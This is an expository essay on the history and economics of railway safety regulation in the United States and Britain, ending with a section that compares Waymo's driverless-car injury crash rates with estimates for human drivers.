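| 1910 | New York passes the first broad state workers' compensation law |
| 1920 | Congress lets the ICC require signalling and train-control devices |

On an August evening in 1871, an express ran into the back of a local train standing at the station in Revere, Massachusetts. Charles Francis Adams, a member of the state's railroad commission, devoted a chapter of *Notes on Railroad Accidents* (1879) to the collision. With public anger on its side, his commission could press companies to improve their brakes and signals, but it could not compel them. In Congress in 1871, Senator Charles Sumner of Massachusetts proposed a federal inquiry into railway deaths. McDonald dates the movement for national safety laws from about this time.

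By the mid-1880s several states had their own safety laws, with conflicting requirements. A freight car might cross half a dozen states on one journey, so some railway officials joined the calls for a single federal rule. From 1887 there was also a federal body, the ICC, that could oversee such a rule. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, calls it the first modern federal regulatory agency.

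The ICC's accident figures helped the unions argue for a federal safety law. *Risk, Disability, and Citizenship* (Williams-Searle, 2008) reports that one trainman in 12 was injured in the year to June 1889. The Brotherhood of Railroad Trainmen petitioned for a law, and President Benjamin Harrison told Congress that the men faced a peril "as great as that of a soldier in time of war". A first bill failed in 1891. Lorenzo Coffin, an Iowa railroad commissioner who also campaigned for the law, describes the effort in *Safety Appliances on the Railroads* (1903).

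The Safety Appliance Act became law on 2 March 1893. From 1898, interstate railways had to use cars that coupled automatically and that workers could uncouple without going between them. Each train also needed enough cars with power brakes for the engineer to control its speed from the locomotive. The fine was $100 for each violation. If equipment that violated the Act injured a worker, the company could no longer argue in its defence that he had assumed the risk.

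The railways asked for more time, and the ICC moved the deadline to August 1900. Coupling killed about 180 trainmen a year during the extension, though some of those deaths would have happened under the new rules too. In 1903 Congress extended the Act to all cars on railways engaged in interstate commerce and required power brakes on at least half the cars in each train. The ICC raised the share to 75 per cent in 1905 and 85 per cent in 1910.

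The law on paying for injuries changed last. Congress passed an employers' liability law in 1906, but the Supreme Court struck it down because it also covered workers who had no part in interstate commerce. The 1908 version covered only workers in interstate commerce. It abolished the fellow-servant rule for them and replaced contributory negligence with comparative negligence. A brakeman who lost $6,000 in an accident that was one-quarter his own fault would have recovered nothing under the old rule, but could now recover $4,500. If the railway's violation of a federal safety law contributed to the accident, the jury could not reduce the award.

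The state compensation schemes that spread after 1910 did not cover railwaymen engaged in interstate commerce. Within ten years of New York's law, 42 of the 48 states had passed similar ones, though New York's highest court struck down the first version of the state's law in 1911 in a case brought by a railway switchman. Williams-Searle argues that the brotherhoods disliked compensation because it set a fixed price on a lost limb, whereas a jury would judge a man's skill and conduct. The companies also preferred lawsuits at first, because they trusted the courts. Once workers began to win regularly, the companies asked for compensation laws instead, but did not get them.

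### The coupler and the air brake

The equipment that Congress required in 1893 was not new. Ezra Miller patented an automatic coupler for passenger cars in 1863, and most railways in the middle and western states were using it by 1870, according to Utah Digital Newspapers' *Use of Car Coupling*. Eli Janney patented a better one in 1873. In his design, each car had a hinged steel hook, shaped like a bent finger, and when two cars met, the hooks closed around each other. The Pennsylvania Railroad made Janney's coupler standard on its passenger cars in 1878.

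Freight cars were harder, because they travelled over many companies' lines and had to couple with whatever cars they met there. The Master Car Builders' Association, which represented railway engineers, took up the problem in 1874 but did not recommend couplers of Janney's type until 1887. A company that fitted them earlier would have gained little. Even if half of all freight cars had automatic couplers and trains mixed them at random, only about a quarter of couplings would have joined two cars that both had them.

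1. The chance that both cars in a coupling have the new device is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent.
2. The chance that one has it and the other does not is 50 per cent. In these couplings a trainman still has to go between the cars and fit a link and pin, now into a device that was not designed mainly for them.
3. When 90 per cent of cars have it, 81 per cent of couplings are fully automatic and 18 per cent are still mixed.

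A company therefore paid the full price of each coupler but got most of the benefit only if its competitors installed them too. It also avoided paying for most of the injuries, which made waiting even cheaper.

The air brake reached passengers quickly and freight crews slowly. George Westinghouse patented his first version in 1869 and soon made it automatic, using compressed air to hold the brakes off so that they came on if the pipe broke. In 1875 engineers working for a British Royal Commission tested eight types of brake in about seventy runs at Newark, England. Westinghouse's automatic brake won clearly, by Adams's account in Catskill Archive. By 1880 American railways had fitted it to 2,211 locomotives and 7,224 cars, according to Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads*.

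Freight trains raised a technical problem as well as a financial one. On a long train, the drop in air pressure that applied the brakes took several seconds to reach the last car, so the front cars braked first and the rear ones crashed into them. The Master Car Builders tested freight brakes near Burlington, Iowa, in 1886 and 1887. Their committee rejected every brake it tested, according to Railway Age's *Notes and News* (1901). Westinghouse then redesigned the valve so that all the cars braked at almost the same time.

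Some railways fitted air brakes to freight cars before the law required it. By 1891 the Northern Pacific, whose trains had to descend long mountain grades, had them on 75 to 80 per cent of its freight cars, according to Stanford University's *Workingmen*. Brakes controlled from the engine let a company run longer and faster trains, so owners had a business reason to buy them. *Air Brakes for Freight Trains* (Usselman, 2012) nonetheless finds that freight trains received them much more gradually than passenger trains did.

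### The lag for each remedy

The result depends heavily on when a remedy counts as workable. Janney's coupler worked on passenger cars in the 1870s, but freight railways had no common standard until 1887. The table uses both dates where they differ.

| Remedy | People it mainly protected | Workable by | Act | Years to the Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block signalling and interlocking on existing lines, Britain | Passengers and train crews | 1870 | 1889 | 19 |
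| Automatic brakes on passenger trains, Britain | Passengers | 1875 | 1889 | 14 |
| Signalling devices, United States | Passengers and train crews | 1879 | 1920 | 41 |
| Automatic freight couplers, United States | Trainmen | 1873 or 1887 | 1893 | 20 or 6 |
| Air brakes on freight trains, United States | Trainmen | 1869 or 1887 | 1893 | 24 or 6 |
| Automatic goods couplers, Britain | Shunters and guards | Disputed | None by 1914 | No end date |

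The American coupler and brake rules took effect in 1900, which adds seven years to each of their figures. The full lag was 13 years from the first common standard. Measured from the original patents, it was 27 years for couplers and 31 for brakes. The British signalling and brake orders also gave companies extra time. The starting date for American signals comes from Adams's book, which *Historical Industry and Safety Overview* cites to show that interlocking and electric signals were available by 1879.

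Legal protection sometimes reached workers before passengers. American trainmen had compulsory couplers twenty years before Congress gave the ICC power over signalling. But passengers often did not need a law, because companies voluntarily fitted air brakes and automatic couplers to passenger trains while freight crews worked with hand brakes and link-and-pin couplers. This matches Narayanan and Kapoor's theory that firms take care when accidents cost them money. The theory fits less well with the Great Northern of Ireland, which carried passengers for years after the Newark trials without an approved brake.

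The six-year lag also makes the railways look better than they should. It starts only when their own engineers agreed on a standard, thirteen years after they began looking for one in 1874. If those years are excluded as part of the search for a workable remedy, an industry can shorten its measured lag by taking longer to choose one.

Liability reform did not have to wait for an equipment standard, but it still took decades. Congress abolished the fellow-servant rule for American railwaymen in interstate work 66 years after Farwell lost his case in 1842, although a few states had acted earlier. British workers waited 47 years from the adoption of common employment, the British version of the rule, in 1850 to the Act of 1897, with partial relief in 1880.

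### Which explanations fit the dates

A lack of statistics could explain the American delay, since Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act within four years of the first national casualty figures, and both the President and the unions relied on those figures. It does not explain the British delay. Companies there had to report workers' deaths from 1871, but Parliament did not give the Board powers over dangerous work until 1900, so 29 years of better figures were not enough by themselves to produce a law. The reporting rule was probably still needed, since Esbester notes that some companies had made no returns under the 1840 Act and others had counted only passengers.

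Disasters could speed up a law that was almost ready. By the time of Armagh, ministers had fourteen years of evidence on automatic brakes, an inspector who had recommended them, and a single Parliament that could require them of every company. American wrecks were just as bad. McDonald lists 66 deaths at Camp Hill, Pennsylvania, in 1856 and 86 at Ashtabula, Ohio, in 1876, but Congress passed no safety law after either. The Safety Appliance Act followed no single disaster, because couplings killed men one or two at a time, usually out of public view. In 1898, 542 British railway workers died on the job, about as many people as seven Armagh collisions would have killed.

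The division of authority between the states and the federal government explains much of the American delay, since a state could not easily set equipment rules for cars that spent most of their time elsewhere. It also delayed liability protection for railwaymen by two years, when the Supreme Court struck down the 1906 liability law. But Britain, which had no such division, took longer to protect its shunters.

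The lack of a common coupler was an obstacle in both countries, and agreement was harder in Britain because collieries and other private owners held many of the wagons. Still, the American engineers settled on a standard only after Massachusetts had started to legislate, and Congress then made it universal. A government that waits for an industry to agree on a standard may remove the industry's main reason to agree. The British Commission fairly objected that wagons designed for chains and side buffers could not simply be fitted with Janney's coupler, but the 1900 Act set no deadline for finding a better one.

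Company influence fits the timing of British regulation well. Esbester describes how railway directors in Parliament blocked or weakened bills, and how companies answered each threat of regulation by promising to act voluntarily. They also refused to recognise the unions that might have pressed for safety. These tactics became less effective from about 1890, as the number of railway directors in Parliament fell, labour representation grew and railway unions became stronger. The Acts of 1893, 1897 and 1900 were passed in this period.

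Union pressure also fits the timing of the American legislation. The trainmen's brotherhoods formed national organisations between the 1860s and the 1880s, and their petition preceded the President's appeal to Congress. Union pressure is a less persuasive explanation for passenger safety laws, since passengers gained the British Act of 1889 without a union. Passengers had press attention, could sue and rode the same trains as members of Parliament, whereas workers needed an organisation to make their deaths a political question.

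### Why regulate instead of relying on lawsuits

In 2003 the economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer offered an explanation for why governments also chose regulation, such as inspectors and equipment rules, when stronger lawsuits alone might have made companies safer. In their model, which Fishback (2006) sets out in *The Irony of Reform*, a firm will subvert the legal system, lawfully or not, whenever this costs less than obeying it. It may hire the best lawyers, delay cases, lobby for friendly judges or bribe juries. Large damages make these methods more worthwhile.

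In a hypothetical example, a safety device costs a railway $3,000 a year and prevents an accident that would otherwise happen once in ten years and cause $50,000 of harm.

1. With honest courts, the railway expects to pay $5,000 a year in damages without the device, so it buys the device.
2. Suppose it can escape any judgment by spending $10,000 on lawyers and delay. The expected cost of going without the device falls to $1,000 a year, and it does not buy it.
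3. Now an inspector checks every year and fines the railway $4,000 if the device is missing. Escaping the fine would still cost $10,000, so it is cheaper to buy the device.

Small fines work because the railway has to pay them often and gains too little by fighting them. Inspectors also have less to prove. Under the Safety Appliance Act, they needed to find only that a car lacked the required coupler, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1908 that a company could not excuse defective equipment by showing it had taken reasonable care.

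The model fits large companies especially well, because one lost case can set a precedent for hundreds more. But Fishback and Kantor found little evidence that employers bribed judges or juries in injury cases. Railways also did not need to subvert a legal system whose fellow-servant rule already excused them. The model also predicts a move away from lawsuits, but Congress strengthened railwaymen's right to sue in the same period that it regulated equipment.

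### Large employers and the laws meant to restrain them

Companies that cannot stop a law may still shape it. Fishback tested this by examining whether American states with larger employers passed mine and factory safety laws earlier or later between 1869 and 1930, and what those laws covered. If large firms obstructed reform, the laws should have come late, covered little and had few inspectors. Early, well-funded laws would mean either that reformers had won or that large firms had wanted rules that would burden smaller competitors.

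After accounting for other influences and examining how states wrote and enforced the laws, Fishback concluded that large coal companies had mostly obstructed reform. They narrowed the rules, weakened enforcement and favoured provisions that inspectors used more against miners than against managers. Mining states with larger mines tended to legislate earlier, but they also had stronger unions and bigger coal industries.

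In manufacturing, by contrast, states with larger factories adopted safety laws earlier. This could mean that reformers succeeded or that big manufacturers were raising their rivals' costs, and Fishback's evidence cannot fully distinguish between these explanations. He found that manufacturers sometimes shaped the laws to suit themselves, and that states often enforced them poorly.

Both kinds of behaviour appear in the history of railways, which his study does not cover. British companies obstructed worker protection for decades, then accepted an Act that let them appeal against each rule. In the United States, a railway that had already bought air brakes, like the Northern Pacific, stood to gain from a law that made its competitors buy them too. This could help explain why some railway officials supported federal rules while most companies opposed them because of the cost.

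## Before-and-after studies: what made railways safer

American railway work was much safer by the 1920s than it had been in the 1890s, and most of the safety laws date from the years between. The timing does not prove that the laws caused the improvement, because the machinery, the workforce and the companies' finances were changing too. Railways may have bought safer equipment because it also saved them money, or because Congress forced them to. Or new liability laws may have made accidents so expensive that managers worked to prevent them. Each of these causes would have produced a different pattern of improvement.

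| Explanation | Which deaths should fall | When they should fall |
|---|---|---|
| Owners wanted the equipment anyway | Deaths from dangers that also wasted time or wrecked property | Once the equipment works well, with or without a law |
| Congress made equipment compulsory | Deaths from the dangers that the rules cover | Around the deadline, and most at companies that had held back |
| Liability made accidents expensive | Any deaths the company could prevent cheaply, among people it had to pay for | After the liability law |

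If experience alone made railways safer, deaths from every cause should have fallen gradually, whatever happened to laws or profits.

### Couplers and brakes

Aldrich's account combines the first two explanations. After 1888 the railways began to fit better brakes and couplers to freight cars, because the equipment raised productivity as well as safety. The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 sped up a change that had already started.

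*The impact of early safety legislation* (Hersch and Netter, 1990) studies the Act, whose effect is hard to measure because the equipment, the statistics and the law all arrived within about five years. Aldrich's death rates still allow a rough test. Between 1895 and 1901, the death rate among American trainmen fell by 35 per cent for coupling and 17 per cent for braking, but rose by more than 60 per cent for all other causes together. Traffic was recovering from a depression, which should have pushed every rate up, so something specific must have protected the men from the two dangers that the Act covered. General experience is an unlikely explanation, since it should have reduced deaths from collisions as well.

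British railways kept their old couplings, so they provide another comparison. Between 1889 and 1901, coupling deaths per thousand trainmen fell by 21 per cent in Britain and 55 per cent in the United States. If the American rate had fallen only as fast as the British one, it would have been 1.36 per thousand in 1901 instead of 0.78. Among 180,000 trainmen, roughly the number in 1893, the difference is about 100 deaths a year. This estimate is rough because American coupling was more dangerous to begin with, which left more room for improvement, and because the first American figure may be from 1893 rather than 1889.

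Both comparisons are good evidence that the equipment worked, but they do not show how much of its adoption was due to the law and how much to the owners' own interest. More than half of the American fall in coupling deaths had happened by 1895, five years before the final deadline. That fits Aldrich's view that owners wanted the equipment, but companies that knew a deadline was coming also had a reason to start early. The law probably mattered more for couplers than for brakes, because a company gained little from automatic couplers until others fitted them too.

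Congress passed many more equipment rules after 1900. The Ash Pan Act of 1908, for example, banned locomotives whose ash pans a worker could empty only by crawling underneath. Aldrich thinks most of these rules did a little good but had a small effect together, because they dealt with minor risks. *Historical Industry and Safety Overview*, by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, attributes much of the fall in deaths by the 1920s to the early safety laws. The Office counts the liability law of 1908 among these laws, and Aldrich considers that law far more important than the later equipment rules, so the two disagree less than they seem to. The Office also only compared death rates before and after, which cannot show which law was responsible.

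### When a death became expensive

The 1908 law removed or weakened the legal defences railways had used against injured workers' claims. According to Aldrich, a worker's death had once cost a railway perhaps $200, and now cost $2,000. These are round numbers, but a tenfold increase would change which safety measures a manager found worth buying.

Suppose a railway has 10,000 workers, of whom 25 die in an average year, and its manager can choose from four safety measures. He cares only about the company's money, so he buys any measure that costs less than the payments it avoids.

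| Measure | Yearly cost | Deaths prevented a year | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking gaps in the track that trap feet | $600 | 4 | $150 |
| Lighting the yards at night | $3,000 | 3 | $1,000 |
| Running a safety department | $9,000 | 5 | $1,800 |
| Raising low bridges | $20,000 | 4 | $5,000 |

1. At $200 a death, he buys only the first measure, which costs $600 and avoids $800 in payments. Twenty-one workers still die each year.
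2. At $2,000 a death, he buys the first three, and deaths fall to 13.
3. He still leaves the bridges alone, because raising them would cost $20,000 and avoid only $8,000 in payments. If each family loses fifteen years of a $600 wage, the four families lose $36,000 between them. The bridges are worth raising, but the company still pays for too little of the loss to do it.

This example leaves out wages. If dangerous jobs pay more, a railway that prevents a death may also save some of that extra pay, so the manager should buy a measure whenever:

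cost of the measure < deaths prevented × (payment per death + extra wages per death)

If extra pay had covered each family's whole loss of $9,000, the 1908 law would have increased the full cost of a death from $9,200 to $11,000, or by about a fifth instead of tenfold. The manager in the example would then have raised the bridges long before 1908.

Railways did not behave as if a death cost them that much. According to Aldrich, large companies suddenly became interested in safety when the payments rose. The extra pay may have covered only part of the loss. A company that made braking safer would also have had to keep paying the usual rate, because brakemen knew the work was dangerous everywhere but could not easily tell that one railway had reduced the danger. By contrast, each company bore the cost of payments to its own workers' widows.

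Large railway, mining and manufacturing companies set up safety departments run by engineers, and committees of managers and workers. In 1913 they founded the National Safety Council to share what they learned. Aldrich's account in *Safety First* centres on a change in employers' beliefs. They had blamed workers for accidents, but now accepted that managers were responsible too.

Simply comparing the years before and after the law would be misleading, because Congress passed it in April 1908, during a slump. Accidents usually fell in slumps, partly because companies had fewer new recruits, who were the most likely to get hurt. The death rate for railway workers rose again as business recovered, and its steady decline began only in 1910. That timing fits the cost explanation if companies needed a few years to organise their safety work.

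Labour turnover also fell in the same period, so fewer workers were new to the job. Congress had limited working hours in 1907, and in 1920 it let the ICC require signalling. The equipment rules and the liability law also strengthened each other. Under the text in the U.S. Code (1958), a company that broke any safety statute could not argue that the injured worker had accepted the danger. Each new equipment rule therefore raised the cost of an accident at a company that ignored it, so researchers cannot fully separate the effects of the rules from those of the liability law.

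Passenger deaths help to check how much the 1908 liability law improved safety, because it covered only employees. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, 72 passengers died in about 34 billion passenger-miles in 1929, or one for every 470 million, compared with one for every 58.9 million in 1903. The 1929 mileage includes electric railways, which may exaggerate the improvement, but the risk had clearly fallen greatly. Workers' annual death rate fell by about 70 per cent between 1907 and 1929. The law can't have been the main reason that passengers became safer, so it may not account for all of the workers' gain either. Better signals and track would have protected both groups, and owners had reasons besides the law to prevent wrecks.

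Better evidence for the cost explanation comes from employers whose costs did not change with their accident record. Small manufacturers paid much the same insurance premium however many workers they injured, and Aldrich reports that they were less successful than large firms at reducing accidents. Small firms also had less money for engineers, so the premium may not fully explain the difference.

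In Britain, the death rate among trainmen fell by 24 per cent between 1889 and 1895, and by 31 per cent between 1895 and 1901. The Workmen's Compensation Act was passed in 1897, during the second period. The faster decline fits the cost explanation, but most of it could have continued a trend that began before the Act.

### Workers' compensation, wages and accidents

The 1908 law applied to all interstate railways at once, so there is no similar group of American railways to compare them with. Workers' compensation, which raised the cost of accidents in other industries, is easier to study because the states adopted it in different years. Economists can therefore compare states that had adopted it with states that had not in the same year, and so in the same boom or slump.

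Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, found that total benefits for injured workers rose by 75 to 200 per cent as a share of wages. Under New Jersey's law of 1911, the family of a man killed at work who had earned the average national wage of $14.83 a week received $6.67 a week for almost six years. At 5 per cent interest, those payments were worth $1,840 when they began, or about two and a half years' pay. In Ohio in 1915, 2.9 per cent of bereaved families received nothing, compared with 45 per cent in the earlier surveys.

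Reformers expected employers to bear this cost, but some employers disagreed. When Washington State considered a two-cent levy for a first-aid fund in 1911, one employer predicted that the money "will come from the laboring man" through lower wages. Fishback and Kantor tested whether wages fell, using hourly pay in coal mining and lumber and the wage scales in building unions' contracts. They allowed for product prices, skill, working time and regional differences.

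| Industry | Fall in hourly pay after the switch | Pay lost for each extra cent of expected benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Coal mining | 2.16% | 1.72 to 2.5 cents |
| Lumber | 1.60% | 0.69 to 1.04 cents |
| Unionised building trades | 0.33%, too small to distinguish from zero | None |

An employer had to spend about 1.67 cents on insurance to provide one cent of expected benefits, because the insurer had costs of its own. Coal miners therefore appear to have paid the full cost through lower wages, and lumber workers a large part of it. Unions in the building trades prevented such a cut. The estimates suggest that unions also protected their members in coal mining, but this evidence is weaker because in one version of the calculation union miners lost slightly more than non-union miners.

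Workers who paid for their own compensation could still gain from it, because before the switch they had trouble buying accident insurance. In 1919 Aetna would sell a physician $10,000 of cover against accidental death, but its limit for a coal miner could be as low as $250. Many families had to rely on savings. Using a federal survey of 7,475 working-class households from 1917 to 1919, Fishback and Kantor found that families saved less where accident benefits were higher. A worker who moved from Virginia, which had no compensation law yet, to Maryland, which did, could cut his yearly saving by $13 to $18 and spend the money on his family. He probably would not have done this if he could already buy as much insurance as he wanted.

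The effect on accidents was mixed. Higher injury payments give the employer a reason to prevent accidents, but they also reduce the worker's financial loss from an injury, so the worker may take less care, which economists call moral hazard. In an algebraic model, Fishback and Kantor show that the employer will buy more safety equipment even if wages fall, as long as each further increase in danger adds no more to wages than the last. The model cannot predict how workers will respond, so finding the net effect on accidents requires data.

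Researchers mostly study deaths, because the new workers' compensation laws changed what people reported. Fishback and Kantor (2000) find, in the appendixes to *A Prelude to the Welfare State*, that reported serious injuries rose two- to tenfold after the switch to compensation, with no such jump in reported deaths. From the injury counts alone, a researcher could easily conclude that compensation had made work several times more dangerous.

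The economist James Chelius studied manufacturing using death certificates from 26 states between 1900 and 1940. He found that deaths from machinery other than motor vehicles fell under both employers' liability laws and workers' compensation. But he had to divide deaths by each state's whole labour force, since nobody had recorded how many hours people spent near machines. David Buffum reanalysed the data in 1992 and got the same result using Chelius's method with more control variables. With other methods the fall was smaller, and he could not rule out that workers' compensation had no effect.

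In coal mining, employers' liability and workers' compensation laws seem to have increased deaths. Fishback compared 23 coal states from 1903 to 1930, allowing for state regulations, coal prices, machinery, strikes and the number of days worked. Liability laws were associated with a 20 per cent higher death rate, and compensation laws with a 28 per cent higher one. The 20 per cent increase amounts to one more death a year for every 965 men working an average year. Buffum, using his own data, found increases of 25 and 19 per cent. Better reporting may explain part of these increases, but the coal statistics were better than most.

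Fishback and Kantor's explanation is that miners, rather than employers, controlled the danger. A miner worked in a separate room far underground and was paid by the ton. He could stop to prop up the roof, or load another car first and risk a fall. Once he could expect compensation, he had more reason to take that risk. A factory foreman could talk to sixty men in two hours, but visiting sixty miners took all day, so mine owners found it cheaper to pay for the extra accidents than to prevent them.

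Fishback and Kantor say the miners were certainly not worse off, because they had chosen higher earnings over safety. That holds only if miners judged the risks accurately. A roof fall could kill a man who expected only a minor injury, and his widow would bear the harm without having made that choice.

Buffum found that the federal liability law reduced railway accidents. Social History Portal's *Origins of Workers' Compensation*, a review of Fishback and Kantor's book, contrasts this with the rise in coal mining accidents. But Fishback and Kantor describe the law as the 1906 version, which the Supreme Court struck down. If Buffum counted 1907 as a year under the law, his "before" and "after" periods are partly mixed.

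In Farwell's case, Chief Justice Shaw claimed that workers could prevent accidents better than their employer. The coal results suggest that this was partly true of miners. It fit railways poorly, because the company chose the couplers, the signals and the height of the bridges.

### The decline of the 1960s and the deregulation of 1980

The death rate for American railway workers fell by almost 5 per cent a year between the 1920s and the mid-1950s, then rose for about two decades. Aldrich describes a similar reversal in American industry generally in the 1960s, when a booming economy pushed injury rates up. Railways were also losing passenger traffic, which left more of the workforce in dangerous freight work, and heavier cars were damaging the track. Many safety departments had become inactive, workers no longer took much part in them, and derailments rose sharply.

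Railways were also short of money. Their share of intercity freight fell from 75 per cent in 1929 to 40 per cent in 1970, as lorries and pipelines took their business. In its 1978 overview, the Office of Technology Assessment named the industry's economic condition as the main reason for the growing loss and damage from train accidents. In 1970, Congress responded to the accidents by giving the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), a new regulator, authority over almost every aspect of rail safety. The Staggers Act of 1980 then let railways set most of their own prices and made it easier for them to abandon unprofitable lines.

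The most serious argument against crediting safety laws comes from Ellig and McLaughlin. Their paper, *The Regulatory Determinants of Railroad Safety*, compared the effects of safety regulation and the Staggers Act, which loosened price controls, on large freight railways from 1975 to 2013. Accidents fell from more than 11,000 in 1978 to 1,867 in 2013, although the distance travelled by trains doubled. Ellig and McLaughlin attribute about 89 per cent of the fall in the accident rate to the Staggers Act. They argue that price controls had left railways too poor to maintain their track. After the Act, in their view, companies invested, closed little-used routes, and ran more trains that carried one cargo straight through, which reduced the dangerous work of sorting cars in yards.

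Ellig and McLaughlin measure regulation with RegData, a database that counts terms such as "must", "shall" and "prohibited" in federal regulations and uses machine learning to estimate which industry each rule affects. By this measure, safety rules for railways quadrupled after 1975, but added little to safety once prices were deregulated. The rules helped more before 1980, when companies had weaker reasons of their own to prevent accidents. Ellig and McLaughlin suspect that many rules achieved little because they specified a design instead of a result.

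Both researchers worked at the Mercatus Center, which built RegData and generally favours less regulation. That is a reason to read their method closely, though the *Review of Industrial Organization* did publish the study. A larger problem is that the Staggers Act covered every big freight railway, so the study compares years and has no group of railways that stayed under the old system. The statistical model lets the Act's effect grow over time. In one version, the estimated reduction in accidents per hundred million miles is 1,873 minus the result of dividing 1,139 by the number of years since 1980. The reduction is therefore 734 after one year, about 1,760 after ten and about 1,840 by 2013. Anything else that improved quickly in the 1980s and then levelled off, such as better management or the delayed effect of the 1970 law, would produce much the same pattern.

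Counting words also gives a trivial paperwork rule the same weight as a vital one. The requirement for automatic couplers would add only a few words to the total, and it was in force throughout the period. The study therefore provides evidence about adding rules in the late twentieth century, but little about what the 1893 Act achieved.

It also measures accidents that damage trains or injure people. A derailment is expensive for the railway whoever else it hurts, so owners have good reason to prevent such accidents when they can afford to. They had much less reason to replace the link-and-pin coupler, which mainly hurt workers. Railway workers' death rate fell most from 1910 to the mid-1920s, while the ICC was regulating prices.

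McLaughlin still cites the study in *The Railway Safety Act Targets the Wrong Margin*, which opposes a bill that would add safety rules for American railways. ICLE's *How the Railway Safety Act Risks Derailing Innovation* (2026) makes a similar case from the recent safety record, including an all-time low of seven employee deaths on duty in 2023. But the railways achieved that record under both freer prices and four times as many safety rules.

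### Money, motive and the people outside both

The liability law of 1908 and the coupler rules remained in force throughout the decline of the 1950s and 1960s. Making accidents expensive was evidently not enough when companies had little money to spend on preventing them. Profit was not enough by itself either, because before 1908 a death cost a railway so little that even one that could afford better lighting or higher bridges had little financial reason to pay for them. The evidence suggests that railways became safer when companies could prevent the harm, could afford to, and stood to lose if they did not. Companies had a reason to adopt air brakes because the brakes raised productivity. Legislation gave the slower companies a reason to adopt couplers, and liability gave companies a reason to reduce many smaller dangers that no rule mentioned.

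People still argue about how much of the railways' motive for improving safety comes from liability. The SMART Union, which represents workers who sue under the 1908 law and wants to keep it, says lawsuits still push companies to take safety seriously. It quotes Justice William O. Douglas, who wrote that the law was meant to make the industry pay some of the cost of the "legs, arms, eyes, and lives which it consumed". The railways have long tried to have the law repealed.

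The evidence counts most strongly against the idea that experience alone makes a technology safe. American railways had been running for more than a century by 1955, yet their workers' jobs grew more dangerous over the next twenty years.

Most of these studies also leave out people who were neither passengers nor employees, who made up most of the American dead in the early twentieth century. The 1908 law did not compensate trespassers' families, and safer couplers did not protect people walking on the track. Researchers know more about road crossings in recent decades. Mok and Savage (2004) studied 49 states from 1975 to 2001, when collisions and deaths at crossings fell sharply even though road and rail traffic grew. They attribute about two-fifths of the fall to changes that made all roads safer, such as less drunk driving and better emergency medicine, which had little to do with the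 railways.

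## Incident records and field data: who has been harmed by AI so far

Economists could debate the effects of couplers and liability laws because the Board of Trade and the ICC had counted railway casualties and workers. AI has no comparable record. One company's driverless cars have a crash rate per mile, but the evidence on other harms consists of percentages, partial totals and individual cases. The table sorts this evidence by who bears the harm: people who use an AI system, people who work on it or compete with it, and third parties who never chose it.

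| Group | Who they are | What evidence exists |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Passengers in driverless cars | A rate per mile, for one company |
| Users | People in distress who talk to chatbots | An estimated share of users, but no measure of harm |
| Workers | Young people in jobs that AI can partly do | Employment figures with a disputed cause |
| Workers | Data labellers and content moderators | Case reports and one set of medical assessments |
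| Third parties | Other road users near driverless cars | A rate per mile, for one company |
| Third parties | Targets of AI-assisted cyberattacks | Partial counts by developers |
| Third parties | People whom automated systems judge wrongly | Counts in the few cases that officials or courts examined |

### Driverless cars

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated cars. It does not require them to report how far the cars travel, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily.

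According to Waymo's own analysis, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. That is about 180 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. The figures include any crash that hurt someone inside or outside the car, whoever was at fault.

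The human figure is an estimate. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers, describes the method, as does the company's website.

1. They take police records of crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways.
2. They give more weight to the areas where Waymo's taxis drive most, because crashes are more common on dense city streets.
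3. They count vehicles in crashes, not crashes, because Waymo's own figure is also a count of vehicles. Two human drivers who hit each other count as two.
4. They add the injury crashes that people never report to the police, which NHTSA puts at about 32 per cent of the total. This raises the human rate by nearly half.

The last adjustment is the easiest to dispute, because it applies a national estimate to cities where reporting may differ. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's cars would have 74 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, instead of 82 per cent fewer.

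Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared robotaxi crashes with those of human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund. Robotaxi companies have to report trivial crashes that human drivers leave out, so the researchers removed these from the companies' record rather than adding them to the human one. They read the companies' accounts of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept the 22 per cent that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes.

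The two analyses agree on the overall result but differ by city. The figures below are injury crashes per million miles.

| Area | Waymo's analysis: its cars | Waymo's analysis: human drivers | Teoh and colleagues: Waymo's cars | Teoh and colleagues: human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 0.31 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0.39 | 1.73 |
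| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.28 | 1.49 |

Human drivers in San Francisco look five times as dangerous in Waymo's analysis as in the Institute's. Teoh and colleagues averaged over a region that includes Oakland, while Waymo gave more weight to the crowded streets its taxis use. Waymo's weighting is reasonable, because drivers should be compared with others on the same streets. But the 90 per cent reduction Waymo finds in San Francisco depends heavily on the benchmark. In Phoenix and Los Angeles the Institute's method gives larger reductions than Waymo's, so the company does not seem to have picked its method to improve its results.

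Teoh and colleagues still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. They also found that 31 of the 64 cars were empty. An empty taxi has no occupants to injure, which lowers the injury rate even if the driving is no better. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which an airbag opened were also 82 per cent less common. The Institute's researchers add that beating the average human doesn't make a fleet "safe", because the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers.

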